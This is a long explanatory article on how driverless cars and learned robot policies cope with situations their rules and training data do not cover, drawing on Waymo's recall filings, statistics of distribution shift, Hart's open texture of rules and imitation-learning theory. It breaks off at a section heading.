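# How learned robots judge situations that no specification or manual covers

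## What does it mean for a situation to fall outside a robot's specification?

Robots, such as driverless cars, delivery drones and household robot arms, are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them without a person guiding each movement. Engineers write down what a robot must do and under which conditions. They also fit statistical models to recorded data, so that the robot can recognise a pedestrian or grip a cup without anyone having written a rule for it. Both the rules and the data are finite, so robots in streets and kitchens keep encountering situations that neither the rule-writers nor the data collectors had in mind, and they have to do something in them anyway.

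One such situation arose on Friday 6 November 2026, on northbound Interstate 280 at San Francisco. California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were holding traffic behind their patrol cars to clear debris from the road, and a driverless Waymo taxi tried to get past them. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, video from the first row of waiting traffic shows the car edging toward an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer then swerved into the gap, and the taxi settled back into line. Other accounts describe bolder driving. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, describes the taxi rushing at the two patrol cars in the fast lane and then trying to steer around the one that swerved. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that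 it used its turn signal, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. Nobody was hurt. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited the incident when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

The officers were running a traffic break, or rolling road block. As Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens an empty stretch of road ahead, where crews can remove debris or clear an accident. Sometimes the aim is only to slow drivers down before they reach a crash around a blind corner.

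Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California and was confused by the first one, but stayed behind the police car, reasoning that an officer swerving with lights on probably did not want anyone to speed past. A driver who doesn't know the manoeuvre can still recognise the police, see them occupying each lane in turn, and work out that they probably want to keep everybody back. Waiting takes a few minutes, while passing could mean meeting people on foot in the road. This is one motorist's recollection, but traffic breaks could hardly be routine if most newcomers failed to draw the same conclusion.

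### From sensors to action

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to build a robot that learns from data, using an imagined delivery drone and imagined household robot arms. The drone is modular. Its perception system uses sensor readings to estimate where the drone is and what surrounds it. A prediction module estimates what the other things in the scene will do next, a planner chooses a manoeuvre, and low-level controllers drive the propellers to carry it out.

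A chain like this can fail even when no part is obviously broken. Suppose a modular car meets a traffic break (this example is invented and does not describe Waymo's software). The perception module reports a vehicle ahead, moving slowly and sideways. The prediction module treats the sideways motion as an ordinary lane change and forecasts that the lane behind the vehicle will stay free. The planner, which engineers built to make progress without hitting anything, finds a gap and drives into it. Each module has done roughly what its builders asked, but the car is now driving toward people who believe the road is closed.

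The household arms work end to end, meaning that a single network takes in camera images and other observations and outputs movements. Such a network is a learned policy, a model fitted to data that turns a robot's observations into actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and outputs robot movements. An end-to-end policy has no separate list of road users, so an engineer can't add an entry for police. Its behaviour around police cars comes from the examples in its data, which makes the policy flexible but also hard to correct one behaviour at a time.

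### Three different boundaries

A robot has at least three sets of limits. The specification is the written statement of what a system must do and under which conditions. The operational design domain is the set of roads, places, weather and other conditions in which a system is approved to operate. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* uses the term for the conditions engineers specifically designed the system to handle, including time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the data a model learned from. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data in a way that can make the model unreliable, although Sinha and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed precise definition.

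The traffic break seems to have fallen inside Waymo's operational design domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's utilities commission, lists freeways, all speed limits, all rain and fog, and all hours of the day and night. The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. Nothing in that list would rule out I-280 on a Friday in November. The DMV appears to agree. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), it wants evidence, before freeway service resumes, that the cars can respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within that domain. A list of road types and weather describes where a car may drive but contains very little about what other people may do there.

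Snow is the reverse case, because recordings of snowy roads can enter the training data while those roads remain off limits for passengers. Barmann mentions that Waymo's cars are learning to drive in severe winter weather before the company offers rides in it. For a household robot, "Put the pan away" is clearly within the specification, but the pan and the family's living room may resemble nothing in the laboratory where the policy learned.

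The official safety procedures depend on which boundary a situation crosses. Under the California regulations, an automated vehicle falls back when a failure stops it from driving reliably or when it leaves its operational design domain. It then tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for when it cannot or should not continue the trip. A person elsewhere may provide remote assistance, which is information or advice, such as a new goal or an alert that the vehicle needs to stop. The vehicle keeps control of its own driving during remote assistance, which the regulations distinguish from remote driving, in which the distant person steers and brakes in real time.

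On I-280 the car had not left its domain, and no report mentions a broken sensor. The regulations count degraded performance as a failure, but a person or software has to detect it first. If a car's software classes a road block as slow traffic, nothing prompts the car to stop or call for help.

### Four ways to be unprepared

Sometimes no rule covers a robot's situation. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic. Suppose an officer signals the car to stop at a junction, and then a lorry pulls in between them. The car has a clear duty to obey the officer and the traffic light, but neither duty determines how long a hand signal stays in force once the car can no longer see the officer.

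In other situations, two good rules apply but conflict. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove off before the lights went out. In the same passage, Waymo mentions features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, which suggests that the rule to stay put conflicted with a rule to get out of the way. The conflict is plainer in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), where Waymo attributes drives into freeway construction zones partly to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The software wrongly ranked avoiding those hazards above keeping out of closed lanes. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that seven cars passed between the cones marking a closed lane on 18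 May 2026.

The rule can also be clear while the scene is hard to read. InsideEVs describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. The rule about closed ramps was already clear, and rewording it would not have helped cars that did not recognise the signs.

Finally, the training data may contain nothing similar. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that has learned to identify cookware partly from the background, since cooking items usually appear in kitchens. The arm may fail to identify a pan on a sofa, even though the rule is clear and the picture is clear to a person, because the model never had to distinguish the pan from the kitchen during training.

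Real incidents often mix these problems, and it is unclear from the public accounts of I-280 which of them occurred. Barmann wonders whether Waymo's cars recognise police only when their lights are flashing, which would make it a perception problem. The car may instead have recognised the police but ranked making progress above keeping back, or its data may not have included traffic breaks. The diagnosis matters because the repairs differ. Engineers could perhaps write a missing rule or re-rank two existing ones in an afternoon, but neither change would help a perception model that fails to detect the patrol car.

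### Shifted data and two kinds of uncertainty

Statistics offers a more exact vocabulary for the data side of the problem. Write *x* for what the robot observes and *y* for the correct answer, which might be the name of an object or the right manoeuvre. Training data come from a joint distribution

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x),

where p(x) is how often each observation turns up and p(y | x) is how the answer depends on the observation. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then flies at night: the pictures differ, but a tree is still a tree. In a concept shift, the relationship p(y | x) itself changes. As the drone's motors wear out, the same command produces a different movement, and a model of the drone's flight that was accurate last year becomes dangerously wrong.

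The kind of shift depends partly on what the robot can observe. For example, an officer may be holding traffic back at a green light. If *x* contains only the colour of the light, the officer's arrival changes the right response to *x*, which is a concept shift. If *x* also includes a clear image of the officer, the right response to *x* stays the same, and only the frequency of such scenes changes. Adding a sensor can therefore turn the harder kind of shift into the easier one.

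A model can also fail without a distribution shift. Suppose one driving clip in 100,000 contains a traffic break, both in training and on the road. A model that handles every traffic break wrongly and everything else correctly is 99.999% accurate. Sinha and colleagues argue more generally that even when training and use follow the same distribution, a model may predict badly on rare inputs that its finite data barely covered.

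Uncertainty divides in a similar way. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the signal itself, and more training data would not remove it. If *f* ranges over all the models that fit the training data about equally well, the total variance of a prediction splits into two terms:

Var(y | x) = E_f[Var(y | x, f)] + Var_f(E[y | x, f]).

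The first term, aleatoric uncertainty, is the average uncertainty within each model. The second, epistemic uncertainty, is the disagreement between models. For example, ten models might each estimate the chance that a flooded lane is too deep to cross. If all ten put it at 50%, the first term is 0.25 and the second is zero. More training photographs of muddy water would not help, because the water hides the road surface. If five models put the chance at 0% and five at 100%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.25, but all of it comes from disagreement, and more training examples would help. A robot that reports only "50%" does not show whether it needs a better view of the lane or better training.

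Flooding is a real example, although the cars' response to the uncertainty was also part of the problem. Waymo disclosed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross.

Several tools are meant to make use of such doubts. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past cases so that errors stay below a chosen rate, if new cases resemble the old ones. A runtime monitor is a separate system that checks a policy while it runs and warns of likely failure. Unfamiliar situations are difficult for these tools because they don't resemble past cases, so conformal prediction's limit on errors, for example, may not hold.

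### Why the whole robot matters more than one model

Machine-learning researchers usually report a model's accuracy on a fixed set of separate examples. Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should instead care whether the whole machine stays competent when conditions change.

Part of the argument is that some errors do more harm than others. A drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away will probably be unharmed, and one that fails to detect a nearby tree may crash, but each counts as one miss in an accuracy score. Errors also occur in clusters. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 1% of images. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.01 to the tenth power, which is negligible. At night, though, whatever caused the first miss is still there for the second, so ten in a row may be quite likely.

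The robot's actions also affect what it observes next. Engineers might collect data with a slow, cautious drone and use that data to model how other aircraft react. If the finished drone flies aggressively, the other aircraft will react differently and the model will no longer be accurate. A robot also cannot abstain from acting, even when a monitor indicates that its perception has become unreliable. For a drone, an emergency landing on a busy road may be worse than flying on.

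A robot can be more competent than its weakest model because it can slow down, check another sensor, or leave alone an object it does not recognise.

This position paper discusses imagined machines and contains no experiment. It also reports that performance on unfamiliar data often improves most when engineers train larger models on larger and more varied datasets. That improves a component, so model accuracy still matters a good deal. The paper concedes that provable safety guarantees are virtually out of reach without restrictive assumptions, which makes whole-robot competence hard to demonstrate. Still, its central point seems right, and I-280 illustrates it. Recognising police cars accurately would have helped little if the planner had no suitable response to them. The episode ended harmlessly at least partly because officers improvised a block, so the outcome is weak evidence of the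 car's own competence.

### Why a longer manual does not close the gap

Adding a rule never to pass a patrol car that is weaving across the lanes would probably help, but adding rules like this still leaves some situations uncovered. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in a 1958 article and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly excludes an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it excludes a bicycle, roller skates, or a child's electric toy car. General words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases, and Hart called this feature the open texture of rules. Even careful rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so their own aim is partly unsettled. The park's rule-makers wanted quiet, but they never weighed it against a child's pleasure in a toy car, because the question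 had not come up. Somebody has to choose between them when it does. Defining "vehicle" would help with some cases, but the definition would use other general words with doubtful cases of their own.

The documents that govern driverless cars also contain terms that take judgment to apply. Waymo's operational design domain excludes "widespread" snow, so somebody must decide when snow is widespread. The minimal risk condition is for trips that "should not" continue, and somebody must decide which trips those are. The new rule about patrol cars would not settle what to do when the patrol car is swerving around debris, or when the officer inside waves the taxi past.

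A longer manual leaves fewer situations in doubt, and perhaps almost no common ones, but it cannot remove all doubt. A computer can store far more rules than any driver could read, and engineers can keep adding to them. Hogan expects roughly this, with robotaxis improving "recall by recall". Thirty yes-or-no features of a scene already give more than a billion combinations. A single rule can cover millions of them, so the number alone doesn't make the task impossible. However, it is hard to know which combinations need an exception before anyone has met them.

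Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, thought Hart had conceded too little. Suppose veterans want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. If Fuller was right, judging even the apparently clear cases requires a sense of what the rule is for, and a machine that only matches words to objects would sometimes get those cases wrong too.

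Learning from examples has this problem too. Hart considered a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to watch how one behaves. The boy must guess whether it matters which hand his father used or where he put the hat. Every demonstration in a learned policy's data is ambiguous in the same way, and the arm that identifies pans by their kitchens learned to rely on the wrong detail.

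When rules and examples don't cover a situation, a robot has to use judgement. This can simply mean choosing an acceptable action where no rule settles the choice. The definition is based on behaviour, so it leaves open whether the robot understands anything. It also allows more than one right answer. Behind a traffic break, a driver might slow down early or come up close and wait, and either would be acceptable. Delegation means letting the robot's judgement take effect without a human deciding the case first. Any company that runs cars with empty driver's seats delegates a great many small decisions every minute.

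The definition has a weakness, because a car can behave correctly by luck. A car that stays behind patrol cars because its planner happened to find no gap looks the same as one that stays behind because they are patrol cars. A single encounter isn't enough to tell the two apart or to estimate how often the car would get it right. Both require a record of what the car did in many encounters, with varying gaps, lights and officers' movements.

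## What have driverless cars done in situations they were not prepared for?

In the United States, the closest thing to a public record of what driverless cars have done in situations they were not prepared for is a set of recall filings. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, on a form called a Part 573 report, which covers the defect, its cause, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Recalled driverless taxis rarely have to go to a garage. Waymo, for example, owns its cars, so it can send them new software or change where and when they may drive, and it has sometimes finished doing so weeks before filing the form.

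Five of Waymo's recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 concern situations its software handled badly: stopped school buses, flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

### School buses

Drivers must remain stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel approached such a bus from a side street in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then turned briefly right to avoid the bus's front corner, turned left across the front of the bus, and drove down the road past its entire left side. It passed close to pupils who were getting off.

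The car had evidently detected the bus, since it stopped and then steered around it. According to Waymo's later filing with NHTSA, cars could stop correctly and still leave too early because of features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles. These features had not caused this problem before a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how cars predicted what other road users intended to do. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it would drive on to clear the way.

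The input to the rule about priority vehicles had changed, while the streets and the rule itself had not. That input came from another part of the same software. The new method may even have been more accurate on average, though Waymo gives no figures.

The earliest known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, was also on 22 September. The car slowed to 5 mph and went on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and traced the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo sent out a software fix that was supposed to make the cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. By then it knew of 12 citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

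Waymo adds in the filing that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while the cars drove past. That is somewhat reassuring, but drivers have to wait partly because the bus may be hiding a child, and it can block a sensor's view much as it blocks a driver's.

The fix did not end the problem. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district listed at least five violations after Waymo told it about a software fix. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened an investigation covering incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after the last car received the new software.

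On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars, a formal check on whether a remedy worked. Most of the incidents it has identified happened after November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). School authorities have documented 19 school bus safety violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

The count alone does not show that the fix was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the repaired software had been on the road for about twelve when the query opened. If the fix had cut incidents by four-fifths, from ten a month to two, there would still have been more after it (24) than before it (20). The fleet also grew over that year. The later incidents do show that cars kept passing school buses, whether for the old reason or new ones. In one Austin case, a remote worker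 had given the car a wrong answer, which no re-ranking of priorities would have prevented.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

Waymo left the form's box for the cause empty, as it did in the school-bus and construction-zone filings, and this time the description of the defect restates the behaviour without explaining it. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before a flood exposed it.

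Slowing down is a reasonable default when software cannot tell what lies ahead. It shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time, which helps if a closer look will settle the question. Muddy water looks much the same from five metres as from fifty, so a car that slows for it may reach the edge with the software still unable to tell whether it is safe to enter, and with less room to stop. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, because the car behind may not stop in time. Waymo says the defect is limited to higher-speed roads. This may be because the software weighed the risk of entering the water against the risk of being hit from behind, but that is a guess.

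On the day of the flood, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars may drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This interim remedy does not change what a car does once it detects deep water. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

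The restriction moves the judgement from the car to whoever sets the weather controls, which is probably an improvement during a forecast storm. But if a water main burst on a dry afternoon, the weather controls would give no warning and the car would respond to the water as before.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes has lasted longer and has come back after two rounds of repairs. It began with the six missed ramp closures in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo's filing with NHTSA acknowledges that road crews had planned these closures in advance, so the information existed, but not in a form that kept the cars out. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures.

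The seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between lane-closure cones on 18 May, 29 days after the last Phoenix event. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near where several lanes merged. His account would fit Waymo's statement that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, but it is one passenger's impression.

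Waymo's full explanation is that the cars ranked the hazards wrongly "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, and Waymo does not say how many of the seven fit each description. Even engineers with all the data can find the two hard to tell apart. In an invented example, a planner multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the lowest expected harm. Staying in lane means a near-certain conflict with merging traffic, which counts as 4 units of harm. Driving into a closed lane counts as 10, but the perception software estimates only a 30% chance that the cones mark a closure, so the expected harm is 3 and the car drives in.

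If the perception software had put the chance that the lane was closed at 90%, the expected harm would have been 9 and the car would have stayed out. It would also have stayed out if the engineers had set the harm of entering a closed lane at 15, because the expected harm would then have been 30% of 15, or 4.5. An engineer could therefore correctly attribute the original error to either poor recognition or a poor choice of priorities.

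Waymo halted freeway driving again on 19 May and began sending out new software on 16 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to make cars less likely to reach planned closures and to let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

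By the autumn, cars were entering closed lanes again. The recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The attempt to pass a police traffic break on I-280 came a day later. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That condition may not have been met on I-280, where the police were clearing debris.

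The California DMV's freeway ban on Waymo took effect on 11 November. Paoletto quotes the department as citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* reports that the ban applies to both the permit for carrying the public and the permit for driverless testing. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* explains that it remains until Waymo corrects the problems. The DMV has set no end date for its review.

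Waymo went further than the order required and stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). That is a poor description of eleven incidents in 40 days, after two earlier attempts to solve the same problem, though it may be fair as a share of all freeway trips.

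On 19 November Waymo filed a recall over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes. The recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). For now, it is keeping the cars off freeways.

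### Police hand signals

The recall that Waymo filed on the same day for hand signals involved a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 界面, reports NHTSA's description of the defect, in which a car may stop for an officer's gesture and then fail to stay stopped. The recall applies to software older than an update of 17 September 2026. Waymo finished installing the new version on 6 November, thirteen days before it filed the recall.

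The software had recognised the officer and responded correctly to the gesture, but it seems to have had no reliable way to keep following the instruction once the officer was out of sight. A person waiting at that intersection would assume the officer was still behind the obstruction and still wanted traffic to wait. Driving software works out the car's next movement many times a second, largely from what the sensors currently detect. Unless it also stores the instruction, or has learned to behave as if it did, it can lose the reason for stopping when the sensors no longer detect the officer.

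On the road, this looks much like the school-bus failure, because in both cases a car stops correctly and then leaves too soon. But the reported causes differ. The cars left the buses while the lights were still flashing and the stop arm was still out, because another rule took priority. A planner that always gave priority to stationary school buses could still lose track of an officer behind a lorry.

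### Recognition and priority

Some driverless cars identified what mattered in a strange situation and still responded badly. The cars in Atlanta and Austin generally slowed or stopped for the buses before passing them, the car on the flooded road had detected the water, and the car at the intersection had obeyed the officer. The Phoenix cars, and perhaps some of the Bay Area cars, failed because they did not recognise what was in front of them.

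Sharper cameras or a larger perception model would do little to prevent failures like these. Requesting help only when the software is uncertain what it has detected would also do little, because software that correctly identifies a school bus but wrongly ranks moving above waiting may register no uncertainty. The flooded road is different. The filing describes the water as only potentially impassable, so the software did register uncertainty but responded to it wrongly.

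The division is less firm than it looks, because it rests on Waymo's own diagnoses and one event can fit either description, as with the hypothetical planner above. The school-bus failure also began with a wrong prediction about the bus, which then triggered the wrong priority. Still, it is hard to conclude from these filings that object recognition is the main thing missing.

### Which repairs lasted

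Waymo has repaired these problems in two main ways, by changing the software and by narrowing where or when the cars may drive.

| Problem | Repair | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | New software, November 2025 | Most incidents that NHTSA has identified came later |
| Construction zones, Phoenix | Temporary freeway limits and operational changes, from April 2026 | Seven Bay Area cars drove into a closed lane on 18 May |
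| Flooded roads | Limits based on weather and maps, April 2026 | NHTSA required details of a final remedy |
| Construction zones, Bay Area | Temporary freeway halt, then new software, June 2026 | Eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November |
| Police hand signals | New software, complete on 6 November 2026 | Too recent to judge |
| Closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips, November 2026 | Software remedy in development |

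Narrowing the domain works immediately, and for freeways it is almost foolproof, because a car that never joins a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But it does not improve the software, and it limits the evidence, since driverless cars that stay off freeways produce no new record of how they handle closed freeway lanes. The tests with specialists behind the wheel can fill part of that gap. Freeway restrictions have protected people only while they were in force. Both times Waymo lifted one in 2026, its cars entered closed lanes again within months.

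Software repairs let the service continue, but problems with school buses and construction zones both recurred after a repair. This may be partly because a car can pass a stopped school bus for many reasons. It might miss the bus, misread its lights, rank its goals wrongly or receive bad advice from a remote worker. Waymo's engineers found and removed one cause, but the others remained.

Testing may also miss failures that remain after a fix. Waymo reports that it validated the school-bus fix before release but does not say how many encounters it tested. Suppose a repaired car still mishandles one closed lane in a thousand. If engineers test it on 200 closed lanes, the chance that they see no failure is 0.999^200, or about 82%. After release, a fleet of thousands of cars would encounter the remaining failures within weeks or months.

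Some of the June changes belong to neither category. Better information about planned closures lets a car avoid a construction zone without interpreting cones and signs. This approach is attractive because it relies less on the car's judgement, and it might well have kept the Phoenix cars out. But it doesn't help with unplanned hazards, such as debris that has just fallen off a lorry.

The comparison is not quite even, because a restriction keeps cars out of the situations in which a failure could occur, while a software repair sends them back in. We would therefore expect more recurrences after software repairs. Still, the record shows that neither Waymo nor NHTSA could tell from the filing of a remedy whether it would last.

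### What the filings leave out

These documents don't directly show how learned models behave, because Waymo rarely identifies which parts of its software it fitted to data and which parts engineers wrote by hand. The method for predicting other road users' intentions may well be learned, since engineers commonly build such methods from recorded traffic, but the filing does not confirm it. The rule about priority vehicles could be learned or hand-written. The recalls are therefore evidence about complete driving systems, which probably mix both.

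The recall filings also record failures without the successes. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. At that rate, they drove about 18 million miles in the roughly nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, with one citation for every 1.5 million miles. This doesn't measure how well the cars handle school buses, because most of those miles involved no school bus. The filing does not give the share of stopped buses that the cars handled correctly, which would be more useful. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing omits those rates too. Waymo's low overall crash rate doesn't reflect these failures either, because none of the school-bus or closed-lane events in these recalls caused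 a crash.

Nobody knows how many events went unreported. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta bus incident from the news media, and it judged from Waymo's mileage that similar incidents had very probably happened before. When a car passes a bus on an empty street and nobody films it, the incident goes on record only if the company detects and discloses it.

Finally, all of these cases involve one company, Waymo. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, so they have had many chances to meet something unusual, and its filings are detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators use different software in different places, so Waymo's recalls are weak evidence about how their cars would treat a school bus or a traffic officer. Fewer recalls would not show that another company's cars handle these situations better, since the cars might have driven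 fewer miles or the company might have looked less carefully for problems.

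## How well do robot policies cope with unfamiliar objects, rooms and instructions?

Laboratory tests of robot arms and humanoids provide some of the information missing from Waymo's filings. Researchers know that a learned policy controls the movements, can change one feature of a scene at a time, and count every attempt. Most policies in recent tests are vision-language-action models (VLAs).

### How engineers train a VLA

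Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned to connect pictures with words by training on large amounts of both. They then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Many of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's arms remotely.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Each recording is a sequence of observations *o* (images from up to four cameras, plus the positions of the robot's joints) and actions *a* (commands to the joints or the gripper). Training adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

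maximise E[ log π(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−k:t}, C) ].

Here o_{t−k:t} stands for the recent observations and a_{t:t+H} for the next sequence of actions, called an action chunk. *C* is the context, which in most VLAs is only an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". A π0.7 chunk contains 50 actions, or one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 actions, and then the model predicts a new chunk.

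The training formula rewards the policy for matching the recordings, whether or not the robot finishes the task. A vision-language-action (VLA) model therefore learns what demonstrators tended to do given similar camera images and instructions. How it behaves in a new kitchen depends on what the network treats as similar.

Pretraining on pictures and words should help robot policies cope with unfamiliar objects, rooms and instructions. If the pretrained model already links the word "teacup" to many kinds of teacup, the arm can reach for one even if the robot recordings don't include any. Varied robot data should help too, and Ai and colleagues tested this. They trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the robot data that covered the widest range of tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on short tasks that nobody had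 demonstrated.

Language lets a policy reuse parts of what it has learned. If annotators label a stretch of a recording "open the drawer", the model can connect those words to that movement and use it in a different task. π0.7 adds labels for the demonstration's speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether a mistake occurred. When the robot is working, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

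These labels matter because large datasets contain many clumsy recordings. Ai and colleagues trained eight models on laundry folding, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the recordings, with and without the labels. The robot kept improving as the dataset grew when the recordings were labeled, but without labels, adding the poorer recordings could make it worse because the model blended good and bad technique.

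### Shortcuts and compounding errors

A policy can match its training data very well by relying on a cue that predicts the right action in the data but is irrelevant to the task. This is called shortcut learning. The robot arm in the first section did this when it identified pans by the kitchen behind them.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can learn to ignore instructions if the picture alone predicts the action in its training data. Suppose 1,000 recordings show a table with a banana, a spoon and a bowl, and in all of them the demonstrator puts the banana in the bowl. The model can fit these recordings perfectly without using the words. If someone then asks for the spoon, the robot may well pick up the banana. Another thousand recordings of the same task would not help, but a few dozen in which the demonstrator follows different instructions at the same table might.

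Imitation has another weakness, which the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a policy makes mistakes with an average probability of ε per step, measured in the states that the demonstrator visits. The task lasts *T* steps, and each bad step costs at most 1. Writing J for the expected total cost, they proved that

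J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + εT².

The bound grows with the square of *T* because one mistake can lead to many more. If the gripper drifts a few centimetres to the left, the cameras show a view that never appeared in the skilled demonstrations. The error rate ε was measured only on views from those demonstrations, so it gives no guarantee here, and in the worst case the policy gets every remaining step wrong. The chance of making a first mistake is at most εT, and up to *T* steps can then go wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is at most εT².

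With ε = 0.001 and T = 300 (six seconds of movement at 50 steps a second), a policy would average εT = 0.3 bad steps if each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred. The bound allows 0.001 × 300² = 90 bad steps, 300 times as many. If the risk is the same at every step, the worst case is about 45. The full 90 covers policies whose mistakes all come at the start, when they can spoil the most steps. Doubling the length of the task doubles the 0.3 average and quadruples the bound.

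This is an upper limit, and real robots usually do better. If the risk is the same at each step, about 74% of attempts at this task contain no mistake. A gripper that is slightly off target often still grips. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon also proposed a remedy in 2011. The policy acts, an expert labels the right action in whatever states it reaches, and the policy is retrained. When the expert's corrections make recovery possible, total error can grow roughly in proportion to *T*.

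Current training methods use versions of this remedy. The π0.7 data include failed attempts by earlier models and cases where a person stepped in to correct the robot. Action chunks may also help, because a robot that executes 25 actions at a time makes only 12 predictions in 300 steps. But each prediction is harder, and the robot cannot react to anything new during the half second it takes to execute a chunk.

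Neither remedy solves the problem of an unfamiliar room. The bound assumes that the robot starts in the same conditions as the demonstrator. In a new room, the error rate may be higher from the first step.

### Testing one change at a time

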